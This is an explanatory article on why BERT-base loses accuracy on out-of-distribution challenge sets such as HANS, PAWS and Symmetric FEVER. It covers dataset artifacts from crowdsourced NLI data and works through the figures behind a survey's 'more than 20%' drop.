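# Why language-understanding models lose accuracy outside their training distribution: dataset shortcuts and the case of BERT

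## What does it mean to test a language model out of distribution?

Natural language understanding (NLU) is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with whether a computer program understands what a text says. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are collections of texts with questions about them and answers that people have supplied. A model trains on one part of the collection, and its score is usually the share of the remaining examples that it labels correctly. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks into one such benchmark. Scores on it rose from between 60 and 70 at its release to above 90 less than a year later, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers.

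Those scores often did not hold on texts collected in a different way. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a drop in accuracy of more than 20% for BERT-base, a much-studied model of the period. A common explanation is that models learn surface cues that predict the answer in the training data. Making this explanation precise enough to test requires some definitions and one short equation.

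### The tasks and the model

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must output whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral label). The most important NLI dataset for BERT is MultiNLI, or MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs and takes its premises from ten sources, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reprints an MNLI pair with the premise "okay well i live in Carrollton" and the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton." The correct label is neutral, since somebody who lives in Carrollton may well rent a flat there.

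Paraphrase detection is the task of telling whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but not the same as "Flights from Florida to New York", even though the last has exactly the same words as the first. The example comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduced a dataset of pairs like this.

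In fact verification the input is a claim, and the model has to output whether a body of text supports it, refutes it, or contains too little information either way. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, collected 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. The claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is false, and the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" is enough to refute it. (In the full task the system also has to find that sentence.)

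BERT handles all of these in the same two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Pre-training uses 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, all without labels. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random and blanks out most of them, and the model has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. It also has to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source or was picked at random. Fine-tuning then uses the labelled examples of one task. Both sentences go in as a single sequence with a special marker at the front, and the network turns each position into a vector. The marker's vector, 768 numbers long in BERT-base, goes into a small new layer, the classification head, which converts it into one score per label. For three-way NLI the head has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights,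 compared with 110 million in the rest of the model.

Fine-tuning adjusts all of these weights, old and new, to lower the average error on the labelled examples. The error on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. This standard training method is also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). The error depends only on the probability of the correct label, so two models that compute the same probability in very different ways have the same error.

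### Same distribution, different distribution

Write X for the input text and Y for its correct label. A dataset is a sample from some joint distribution P(X,Y), which fixes how often each combination of text and label turns up. The IID assumption (for "independent and identically distributed") is that training and test examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution:

P_train(X,Y) = P_test(X,Y)

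Test data are in-distribution (ID) when P_train(X,Y) = P_test(X,Y) and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the two distributions differ. Du and colleagues define the terms this way, as do Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

A random split of one dataset gives the training and test data the same distribution by construction. Suppose a team collects 100,000 labelled pairs, shuffles them and sets 10,000 aside for testing. Every pair has the same chance of ending up in the test part, so whatever is common in one part is about as common in the other, apart from chance differences. This includes misprints, the writing habits of the people who produced the sentences, and any accidental link between wording and label. If a model learns such a link, the link will also hold in the test part and raise the model's score. The split does not ensure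 that the 100,000 pairs resemble text from anywhere else. Still, random splitting was for decades the usual way to test generalisation in the field; as Hupkes and colleagues describe it, the only constraint was that the training and test data be different.

Official test sets are not always in-distribution, because not all of them come from a plain random split. Thorne and colleagues put all the FEVER claims about a given Wikipedia page in the same part of the dataset. MNLI has one test section from the genres of its training data and another from different genres. Wang and colleagues noticed that Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a GLUE paraphrase task built from questions on Quora, has different label frequencies in its test set than in its training set.

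The training and test distributions can differ in many ways, and which part of the distribution has changed matters a lot for explaining lost accuracy.

In covariate shift, only the inputs change. Suppose a model trains only on conversational premises like the one about Carrollton, and is then tested on a premise from an economics text, such as "an increase in government saving adds to the supply of resources". The vocabulary and sentence length differ, but the criteria for entailment stay the same.

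Label frequencies can differ between training and test data. In FEVER's training data, 55% of the claims are supported, 20% are refuted and 25% are undecidable, while the test set has a third of each. A refuted claim like the one about Fiji has the same wording and the same correct label in either set, but refuted claims are more common in the test set. A model that guesses "supported" whenever the evidence is unclear therefore tends to be right less often on the test set than on the training data.

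A test set can differ from the training data in how a surface cue relates to the label. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but have different meanings. Pairs like this are rare in QQP, where 80% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words are paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues built part of PAWS by swapping words around in Quora questions and having people judge the results. Only 31.3% of the identical-word pairs in that part are paraphrases, so the rule that questions with the same words have the same meaning, which is usually right in QQP, is wrong for most of them.

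The last kind of shift can be ruinous for one model and harmless for another. If the human labels are correct in both datasets, any particular pair of sentences has the same right answer in both, and only the selection of pairs differs. The relation between input and label therefore changes only for a model that looks at the cue and ignores the rest of the sentences.

Yu and colleagues reproduce a toy system with the same structure. A feature X_inv has variance E², where E varies between environments. The target Y equals X_inv plus noise of variance E², and a second feature, X_sp, equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X_inv gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment, while regressing Y on X_sp gives 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 at E = 1 and 0.95 at E = 3. Both features predict Y reasonably well within any single environment, but only the coefficient on X_inv stays correct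 when the environment changes.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

A *dataset artifact* is a pattern that results from how people collected a dataset and that predicts the label without being part of the task. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on an artifact and fails where the artifact no longer predicts the label. It is easy to find an artifact in a dataset and conclude, without testing the model, that it has learned a shortcut.

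Word overlap in MNLI illustrates the difference between a shortcut that exists in a dataset and one that a model has learned. The shortcut is the rule "if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, answer entailment". It gives the right label for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 cases in MNLI's training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. A short script can count these cases without using a language model.

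Testing whether a model *uses* the rule requires examples where the rule gives the wrong label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS for this purpose, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers word overlap and two narrower cases, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. The rule gives the correct label for half of the pairs and the wrong label for the other half.

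McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times, varying only the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. On ordinary MNLI data, all hundred runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. All the runs saw the same artifact in the same data but depended on it to different degrees. Counting cues in a dataset therefore can't show how heavily a given model relies on them, and neither can its in-distribution score, which was nearly the same for every run.

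### How the mix of examples sets the score

Take a test set and a suspected shortcut that yields a label for every example in it. Call an example *agreeing* if the shortcut gives the correct label and *conflicting* if it gives a wrong one. Let there be N examples, a share r of them agreeing. Suppose the model is right on a fraction a of the agreeing examples and a fraction b of the conflicting ones. The number of correct answers is then a × rN + b × (1 − r)N, and dividing by N gives

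accuracy = r × (accuracy on agreeing examples) + (1 − r) × (accuracy on conflicting examples)

This is bookkeeping and holds for any model and any rule. It gets interesting when a and b are far apart. Say a model scores 97% on agreeing examples and 10% on conflicting ones:

| Share of agreeing examples (r) | Points from agreeing examples | Points from conflicting examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
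| 0.9 | 87.3 | 1.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 48.5 | 5.0 | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 18.7% |

The model has the same weights in every row and would give the same answer to any given pair of sentences. Someone who saw only the top row would call it good, even though it does far worse than guessing in the bottom row.

Subtracting one row from another gives the accuracy gap between two test sets as (r₁ − r₂) × (a − b), which is the change in the mix multiplied by the difference in the model's accuracy on the two kinds of example. Between the first two rows, the gap is 0.4 × 87, or 34.8 points. If a equals b, there is no gap at any r. Whoever builds a challenge set chooses its r, so the size of a reported drop is hard to interpret without knowing r.

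The 97% and 10% are invented but roughly realistic. Over the hundred BERT runs, average accuracy was between 96% and 99% on the three groups of agreeing HANS examples, and between 5% and 28% on the three conflicting groups. For word overlap, the averages were 96% and 28%, which gives an overall accuracy of 62% at HANS's r of 0.5. At the r of 0.89 in MNLI's training data, they would give about 89%.

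Most inputs contain no such cue, so the equation needs a third term, equal to their share of the test set times the accuracy on them. In MNLI this term is by far the largest, because the overlap rule applies to only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs (about 0.6%), and the conflicting pairs make up less than 0.07%. On a test set with the same make-up, a model could get every conflicting pair wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A random split can therefore include the relevant examples without the problem showing up in the score.

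The equation is exact within one test set. Using it to predict the score on another test set assumes that accuracy within each group stays fixed while r changes. One reason this assumption can fail is that "conflicting" is a broad category. In the original HANS experiment, BERT was right on 39% of the conflicting pairs built from conjunctions ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist", so "The actor saw the doctor") and on 0% of the subject-object swaps. A larger share of conjunctions among the conflicting pairs would therefore raise b even if r stayed the same.

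The new examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to crowd workers, who got 76% right, whereas an earlier study found that workers from the same population scored 92% on MNLI. The workers in the HANS test scored 75% on pairs where the shortcut agrees with the correct label and 77% on pairs where it conflicts. Because these scores are so close, changing the proportion of agreeing pairs could move overall accuracy by at most two points. Nearly all of the 16-point drop must therefore come from other differences in the data, such as the odd sentences that the HANS templates produce. BERT, by contrast, made almost all of its HANS errors on the conflicting pairs.

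## How much accuracy does BERT lose, and where does the "more than 20%" figure come from?

The "more than 20%" figure comes from one sentence in the survey by Du and colleagues. The sentence doesn't specify the task, the test set, or whether 20% means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. Du and colleagues first posted the survey in August 2022, and *Communications of the ACM* printed it in January 2024.

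The sentence cites only *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author as the survey. BERT-base is too large for many phones and other small devices, so engineers compress it, and the researchers tested whether the compressed models stay accurate on out-of-distribution data. They needed ordinary BERT-base results for comparison, and the 20% figure evidently summarises those results. They write that they care about the compressed models' robustness relative to BERT-base, not about absolute accuracies, but the survey's claim rests on the absolute accuracies.

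### The numbers behind the claim

Du and colleagues fine-tuned uncased BERT-base, which ignores capital letters, separately on MNLI, FEVER and QQP. They trained each model for five epochs, or passes through the training data, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which sets how far each step moves the weights. They averaged the results of three runs. The in-distribution scores come from each dataset's development set, a held-out part with public labels.

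| Training data | ID accuracy | OOD test set | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2% | HANS | 59.8% | 24.4 | 29.0% |
| FEVER | 86.2% | Symmetric FEVER, version 1 | 58.9% | 27.3 | 31.7% |
| FEVER | 86.2% | Symmetric FEVER, version 2 | 64.5% | 21.7 | 25.2% |
| QQP | 90.9% | PAWS-Wiki | 48.9% | 42.0 | 46.2% |
| QQP | 90.9% | PAWS-QQP | 34.7% | 56.2 | 61.8% |

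The relative loss is the gap divided by the in-distribution accuracy, so for HANS it is (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2, or 29.0%. "More than 20%" is a lower bound that holds for every row, whether the loss is measured in points or in relative terms. The gaps range from about 22 to 56 points, with an unweighted average of 34. The survey's figure probably refers to points, because the relative losses would support "more than 25%".

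Even the lower bound is slightly uncertain. The second symmetric FEVER set has only 712 pairs, so the margin of error from sampling is about 3.5 points either way. A true gap of 19 points would be well within that margin.

Accuracy loss measured in percentage points can rank two models differently from relative loss. A model that falls from 90% to 70% loses 20 points, and one that falls from 60% to 41% loses 19. The first loses more points, but the second loses a larger share of its correct answers (32% against 22%). Neither measure shows how much more often a model is wrong. BERT's error rate on HANS is 2.5 times its rate on MNLI (40.2% against 15.8%), and its error rate on PAWS-QQP is seven times its rate on QQP.

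### Symmetric FEVER

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that BERT could label 61.7% of FEVER claims correctly without any evidence, where always giving the same label would score 33.3%. They therefore built a test set in which the claim alone is useless. They started with 239 pairs of claim and evidence from FEVER, and for each one wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence. The new claim and the new evidence stand in the same relation as the old ones, but combining old with new reverses the label. One group of four looks like this:

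| | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." (from FEVER) | "He played for the Giants and no other team." (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." (from FEVER) | refuted | supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." (invented) | supported | refuted |

Each claim occurs once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence, so the words "did not", which usually accompany a refuted claim in FEVER, don't help predict the label here. Two people relabelled 285 of the claim-evidence pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of BERT's errors.

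The 239 groups contain 956 pairs. The file that researchers use as version 1 omits the 239 original pairs, leaving 717. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives this size, while the compression study reports 712 for both versions. Version 2 has new cases, which Schuster, Shah and colleagues split into 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing.

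Leaving out the original pairs affects how to read BERT's 58.9%. Without the top left cell, three cells of the table remain. A model that ignores the evidence and calls the first claim refuted, as FEVER does, gets the top right cell wrong. It gets one of the two bottom cells right, whichever label it gives the second claim, so it scores one in three. The same holds for every group where the model's answer to the original claim matches FEVER's label. BERT scores far above that, so it must be making some use of the evidence.

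BERT may score higher on version 2 because that version still includes the original FEVER pairs, not because its other pairs are much easier. The 712 test pairs in version 2 divide evenly into groups of four, as they would if the originals were included. If BERT got 86.2% of the originals right and 58.9% of the rest, its total would be 65.7%, close to the 64.5% in the table.

Besides the wording of claims, conflicts between the evidence and what BERT learned in pre-training may lower these scores. BERT's pre-training text includes Wikipedia, and much of the invented evidence is false.

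### PAWS

To build PAWS, Zhang and colleagues used a program that tags each word in a sentence by its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. The program then rearranges the words to fit the same sequence of tags. For example, "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched" becomes "Tom looks over Jerry's shoulder and gets punched". A language model scores these candidates for fluency. Only about 3% reached human reviewers, who fixed or rejected the awkward ones. Five raters then judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

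Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so this method produces mostly non-paraphrases. For the Wikipedia part of PAWS, the researchers added pairs by machine-translating sentences into German and back, which usually preserves the meaning while changing a word or the order. "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" came back as "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". As a result, 44.2% of the Wikipedia pairs are paraphrases, compared with 31.3% of the Quora pairs. Models trained on QQP are tested on 8,000 pairs in PAWS-Wiki but only 677 in PAWS-QQP. PAWS-Wiki also differs from QQP in that it consists of encyclopedia sentences rather than questions.

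### What does 34.7% mean?

Random guessing would get about half of the PAWS-QQP pairs right. BERT gets 34.7%, so something must be biasing it towards the wrong answer.

To interpret the number one needs the share of paraphrases among the 677 pairs. The 31.3% is for the whole Quora part, of which these pairs are about a twentieth. The share can be worked out from two other results, however. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, scored BERT-base separately by label and found it right on 96.9% of the paraphrases and 9.8% of the non-paraphrases. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues list the same model's overall accuracy on the 677 pairs as 34.3%. If p is the share of paraphrases, then

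96.9p + 9.8(1 − p) = 34.3

which gives p = 0.28. A program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would therefore score about 72%, and one that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 28%. BERT's 34.7% is close to the second. It treats nearly every pair with the same words as a paraphrase, and the score is low mainly because most of the pairs are not. With the same accuracy on each label, it would score about 80% on a set with as many paraphrases as the identical-word pairs in QQP itself.

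For the other test sets, the next table likewise compares BERT with two programs that don't understand language. One always follows the shortcut that the test set targets, and the other always gives the most common label. The PAWS-Wiki row assumes that the test pairs have the same balance of labels as the whole Wikipedia part, and the row for version 2 of symmetric FEVER assumes complete groups of four.

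| Test set | Always the shortcut | Always the most common label | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 50% | 50% | 59.8% |
| Symmetric FEVER, version 1 | 33% | 53% | 58.9% |
| Symmetric FEVER, version 2 | 50% | 50% | 64.5% |
| PAWS-Wiki | 44% | 56% | 48.9% |
| PAWS-QQP | 28% | 72% | 34.7% |

BERT beats a program that always follows the shortcut by 10 points on HANS and 7 on PAWS-QQP, so by that measure it does about equally badly on both. Its gap is much larger on PAWS-QQP (56 points) than on HANS (24 points), but much of the spread in the gaps comes from how many conflicting examples each team put into its test set.

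HANS also merges MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into a single non-entailment label, so confusing neutral with contradiction counts as an error on MNLI but not on HANS. Scoring MNLI with the same two labels as HANS could turn wrong answers into right ones but not the reverse, so BERT's MNLI accuracy would be at least 84.2%, and the gap between MNLI and HANS would be at least 24.4 points.

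Random guessing also scores higher with two labels (50%) than with three (33%). One way to adjust for this is to measure how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score a model covers. On MNLI, BERT covers (84.2 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or 76% of that distance. On HANS, it covers (59.8 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 20%. This is a larger drop than the 24-point difference in raw accuracy.

### Do other measurements agree?

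Several teams have fine-tuned BERT-base on the same data. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained it for up to 20 epochs.

| Source | MNLI → HANS | FEVER → symmetric (v1 / v2) | QQP → PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, compression study | 84.2 → 59.8 | 86.2 → 58.9 / 64.5 | 90.9 → 34.7 |
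| Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 61.1 | 85.8 → 57.9 / 64.4 | 91.0 → 34.3 |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | 84.4 → 62.9 | | 90.9 → 34.5 |
| Tu and colleagues | 84.5 → 62.5 | | 90.8 → 36.1 |
| Schuster and colleagues | | 86.2 → 58.3 / – | |
| Zhang and colleagues | | | 90.5 → 33.5 |

(The FEVER score from Schuster and colleagues covers only supported and refuted claims.)

For FEVER and PAWS-QQP, the highest and lowest accuracies on each test set are less than three points apart. The HANS results vary more. Tu and colleagues quote 53.8% from the original HANS experiment, and combining that with the results in the table gives gaps from 21.5 to 30.2 points for nominally the same model. One reason is training length. In their own runs, accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The random choices in each run also affect the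 result considerably. The 59.8% figure is an average over three runs of BERT-base, each trained for five epochs, and another lab could get a noticeably different number without making a mistake.

### What the figure does not measure

The five test sets behind the survey's 20% figure are all challenge sets, which researchers built to detect particular shortcuts they suspected models were using. The researchers did not choose the pairs to resemble what users would type, so the figure does not estimate how much accuracy BERT loses in real-world use. A reader could easily take it that way, because the survey gives the figure just after remarking that real-world applications break the IID assumption.

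The same model can lose far less on other data. Utama and colleagues also tested BERT-base on the MNLI section whose genres are absent from the training data. It scored 84.7% there on development data, compared with 84.3% on the familiar genres, so the change of genre did not lower its accuracy. On the "hard" part of the familiar-genre test set, which contains only examples that a model could not solve from the hypothesis alone, it scored 76.8%, which is 7.8 points below its 84.6% on the whole test set. Nobody wrote these hard examples to defeat a model, but they come from the same MNLI collection as the training data, so they can't show how BERT would do on text from a different source.

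### What the compression study found

In their compression study, Du and colleagues mainly found that shrinking BERT lowers its accuracy only a little on the usual benchmark but much more on the challenge sets. They tested two families of methods, distillation and pruning. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT and MiniLM are distilled versions of BERT-base, each with 66 million weights instead of about 110 million. In pruning, the training program removes parts of the network during fine-tuning. The simplest version sets the weights nearest to zero to exactly zero until they make up a chosen share of all the weights, called the model's sparsity.

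To compare the models, the researchers defined a *relative bias*, which is the relative loss of the compressed model divided by the relative loss of BERT-base:

relative bias = [(ID − OOD) / ID for the compressed model] / [(ID − OOD) / ID for BERT-base]

A value above 1 means the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT-base does. DistilBERT scores 82.3% on MNLI and 51.2% on HANS, so its relative loss is 31.1 / 82.3 = 0.378. For BERT-base the relative loss is 24.4 / 84.2 = 0.290, which makes the ratio 1.30. (The paper prints 1.289, which doesn't quite match its own accuracies, but the difference is too small to matter.) DistilBERT is 1.9 percentage points below BERT-base on MNLI and 8.6 below it on HANS. Pruning 40% of the weights has an even more uneven effect, lowering accuracy by 0.2 points on MNLI and 5.1 on HANS. Judged by MNLI alone, the pruned model would seem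 as good as the original.

The ratio becomes misleading once a model's accuracy outside its training distribution can hardly fall further. Going from 60% to 70% sparsity lowers HANS accuracy from 52.8% to 52.2%, yet the relative bias on MNLI also falls, from 1.266 to 1.249, as if the model had become slightly more robust. The ratio falls because MNLI accuracy drops more, from 83.4% to 81.8%, which narrows the gap. HANS accuracy has little room to drop, because a model that follows the shortcut every time still gets 50%. Something similar happens on QQP, where DistilBERT's ratio is only 1.006 because BERT-base already does so badly on PAWS that compression can hardly make it worse.

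Small size alone, rather than compression, might explain these results. To check, the researchers pre-trained a model from scratch with the same number of weights as DistilBERT. Its relative bias, averaged over the three tasks, was 1.130, compared with 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM, and they concluded that compression is partly responsible. The evidence for this is weak. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across its three runs, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be noise. A model that kept only the first six of BERT's twelve layers, without distillation, scored 1.155, almost the same as the distilled models.

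The last experiment compares easy and hard examples within MNLI. An earlier team had split the development set using a model that was given only the hypothesis, without the premise. The 5,488 examples that this model labeled correctly count as easy, and the 4,302 that it got wrong count as hard. With 40% of its weights pruned, BERT was right on 91.0% of the easy examples and 74.9% of the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. With 85% pruned, the gap was 22.7 points. Du and colleagues take this to mean that pruned models overfit the examples that a shortcut can solve. That may be right, but examples that are hard to label from the hypothesis alone may also be hard in other ways, and a weakened model would probably lose the most accuracy on the hardest examples even if it used no shortcut.

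## How do shortcuts get into the training data?

Most cues enter an NLI dataset when people write its examples. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) with about 2,500 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A worker received the caption of a photo and wrote three more: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions included the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. The original caption became the premise, and the three new ones became hypotheses labelled entailment,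 neutral and contradiction.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used largely the same method to build MNLI, which they describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They gave each worker a premise and three text boxes, one per label. Collecting one hypothesis for each label keeps the labels about equally common, so a model that ignores the text can get only about a third of the examples right.

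The workers also had the label before they wrote each sentence, whereas annotators usually read a finished pair of sentences and then choose a label. Because the workers had many premises to get through, any trick that reliably turned a premise into a false sentence would save them time. Using it repeatedly would also leave a recognizable pattern in the sentences labelled contradiction.

### What workers write for each label

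Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for traces that crowd workers had left in the data. One SNLI premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker wrote the entailed hypothesis by dropping the genders ("There are at least three people on a loading dock"), the neutral one by inventing a motive ("A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction by adding "not" ("A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks").

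To find out how common such habits are, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word is equally common under every label, and positive if it appears with this label more often than expected by chance. They added 100 to the raw counts to keep words that occur only a few times from topping the list.

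A worker who needs a sentence that must be true can write a vaguer version of the premise. "Dogs" becomes "animals", "guitar" becomes "instrument", "beach" becomes "outdoors", and exact numbers become "some" or "at least". The worker can also just delete words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailed (8.8 out of 9.2).

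A neutral hypothesis has to include something that the premise leaves open, so workers added adjectives ("tall", "sad", "popular"), superlatives, and reasons introduced by "because" or "to". These additions made neutral hypotheses longer. Their median length in SNLI is 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, so a program that only counts words would do better than guessing.

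For contradictions, workers used the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or chose an activity, such as sleeping, that rules out most others. The word "cat" is also typical of contradictions, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

The example in the instructions may have caused some of this. It contains both "animals" and "outdoors", it drops the number of dogs, and its neutral sentence adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but they did not test this by collecting new data with a different example.

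Short phrases can predict the label even better than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, and computed how often each pattern comes with each label:

| Pattern in the hypothesis | Dataset | Label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in this picture" | SNLI | entailment | 96.4% |
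| "tall human" | SNLI | neutral | 99.7% |
| "Nobody" | SNLI | contradiction | 99.7% |
| "There is an" | MNLI | entailment | 68.8% |
| "because he was" | MNLI | neutral | 77.8% |
| "There are no" | MNLI | contradiction | 92.4% |
| "Nobody" | MNLI | contradiction | 77.1% |

The patterns are weaker in MNLI, perhaps because its premises come from many genres, so annotators don't rely on the same few tricks for all of them. In both datasets, the patterns sometimes point to the wrong label. For example, the word "no" points to contradiction 82.7% of the time, but an SNLI premise about a bare-chested man squeezing his head and arm into a toilet seat entails a hypothesis about "a gentleman with no chest hair".

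Liu and colleagues counted how often strong patterns in the SNLI test set point to the correct label. They counted a pattern as strong if it occurs with one label at least 80% of the time. The strong patterns in an example all pointed to the correct label in 1,760 cases and all pointed away from it in 327, so they were right in 84% of these cases. In MNLI's familiar genres, with a cutoff of 70%, the counts were 1,032 and 410, so the patterns were right in 72%.

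### Guessing the label without the premise

If the hypotheses contain this many cues, a model should be able to guess the label without the premise. Researchers call a model that receives only part of the input a partial-input baseline. Gururangan and colleagues trained one with fastText, a simple off-the-shelf text classifier that looks at which words and pairs of adjacent words occur in a sentence. It received the hypotheses and their labels, but never a premise. Liu and colleagues later trained a small network on nothing but their patterns, and it did almost as well:

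| Accuracy | SNLI | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Word patterns, hypothesis only | 64.4% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

These accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose that the cues settle the label for a share k of the examples and that the classifier guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/3. An accuracy of 67.0% gives k = 0.51, and 53.9% gives k = 0.31. By this rough estimate, cues in the hypothesis alone settle the label for about half of SNLI and three-tenths of MNLI.

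Many datasets have this problem, but not all. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. The claims in FEVER have the same weakness, since BERT reached 61.7% accuracy without seeing the evidence.

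A partial-input baseline gives only a lower bound on the cues in a dataset. A stronger classifier may find more, and no hypothesis-only classifier can detect a cue that depends on both sentences, such as the words they share. A dataset could therefore contain many shortcuts even if the baseline fails on it.

If the cues come from the way workers write, they should also work on other datasets made the same way and be less useful elsewhere. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* by training hypothesis-only models on one dataset and evaluating them on another. They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score for a label to a random example with that label than to a random example without it.

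| Trained on hypotheses from | SNLI | MNLI, familiar genres | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| MNLI | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

SNLI and MNLI share many cues, as expected. Researchers built SICK and JOCI by pairing sentences automatically and having people judge the pairs, so nobody wrote hypotheses to fit a label. On JOCI, the SNLI cues are useless and the MNLI cues are slightly misleading, which supports the idea that the cues come from the writing task. But the cues still help predict labels on SICK, so writing to fit a label can't be their only source.

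In their review *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) similarly state that negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text from more natural conditions. If so, a model that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction will make mistakes on ordinary text, even if nobody is trying to trick it.

Having workers label examples instead of writing them is an obvious fix, but it did not produce better training data in one trial. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) tried two methods in which a program creates candidate pairs and people only label them. They gave every method the same amount of paid time and collected more than 3,000 examples with each. Models trained on the automatic pairs did not generalise better to other NLI data or transfer better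 to other tasks than models trained on worker-written pairs. The datasets were small compared with MNLI, so a larger trial might come out differently.

### Overlap, position and style

Deleting words from a premise to get an entailed hypothesis creates a cue that needs both sentences. The word-overlap rule from HANS has two stricter versions, and McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each of the three:

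| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up entirely of words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but not as one unbroken stretch. Of these pairs, 884 are supporting and 189 are contradicting, so the rule is right in only 82% of them. It is most reliable when the worker copied an unbroken stretch of the premise.

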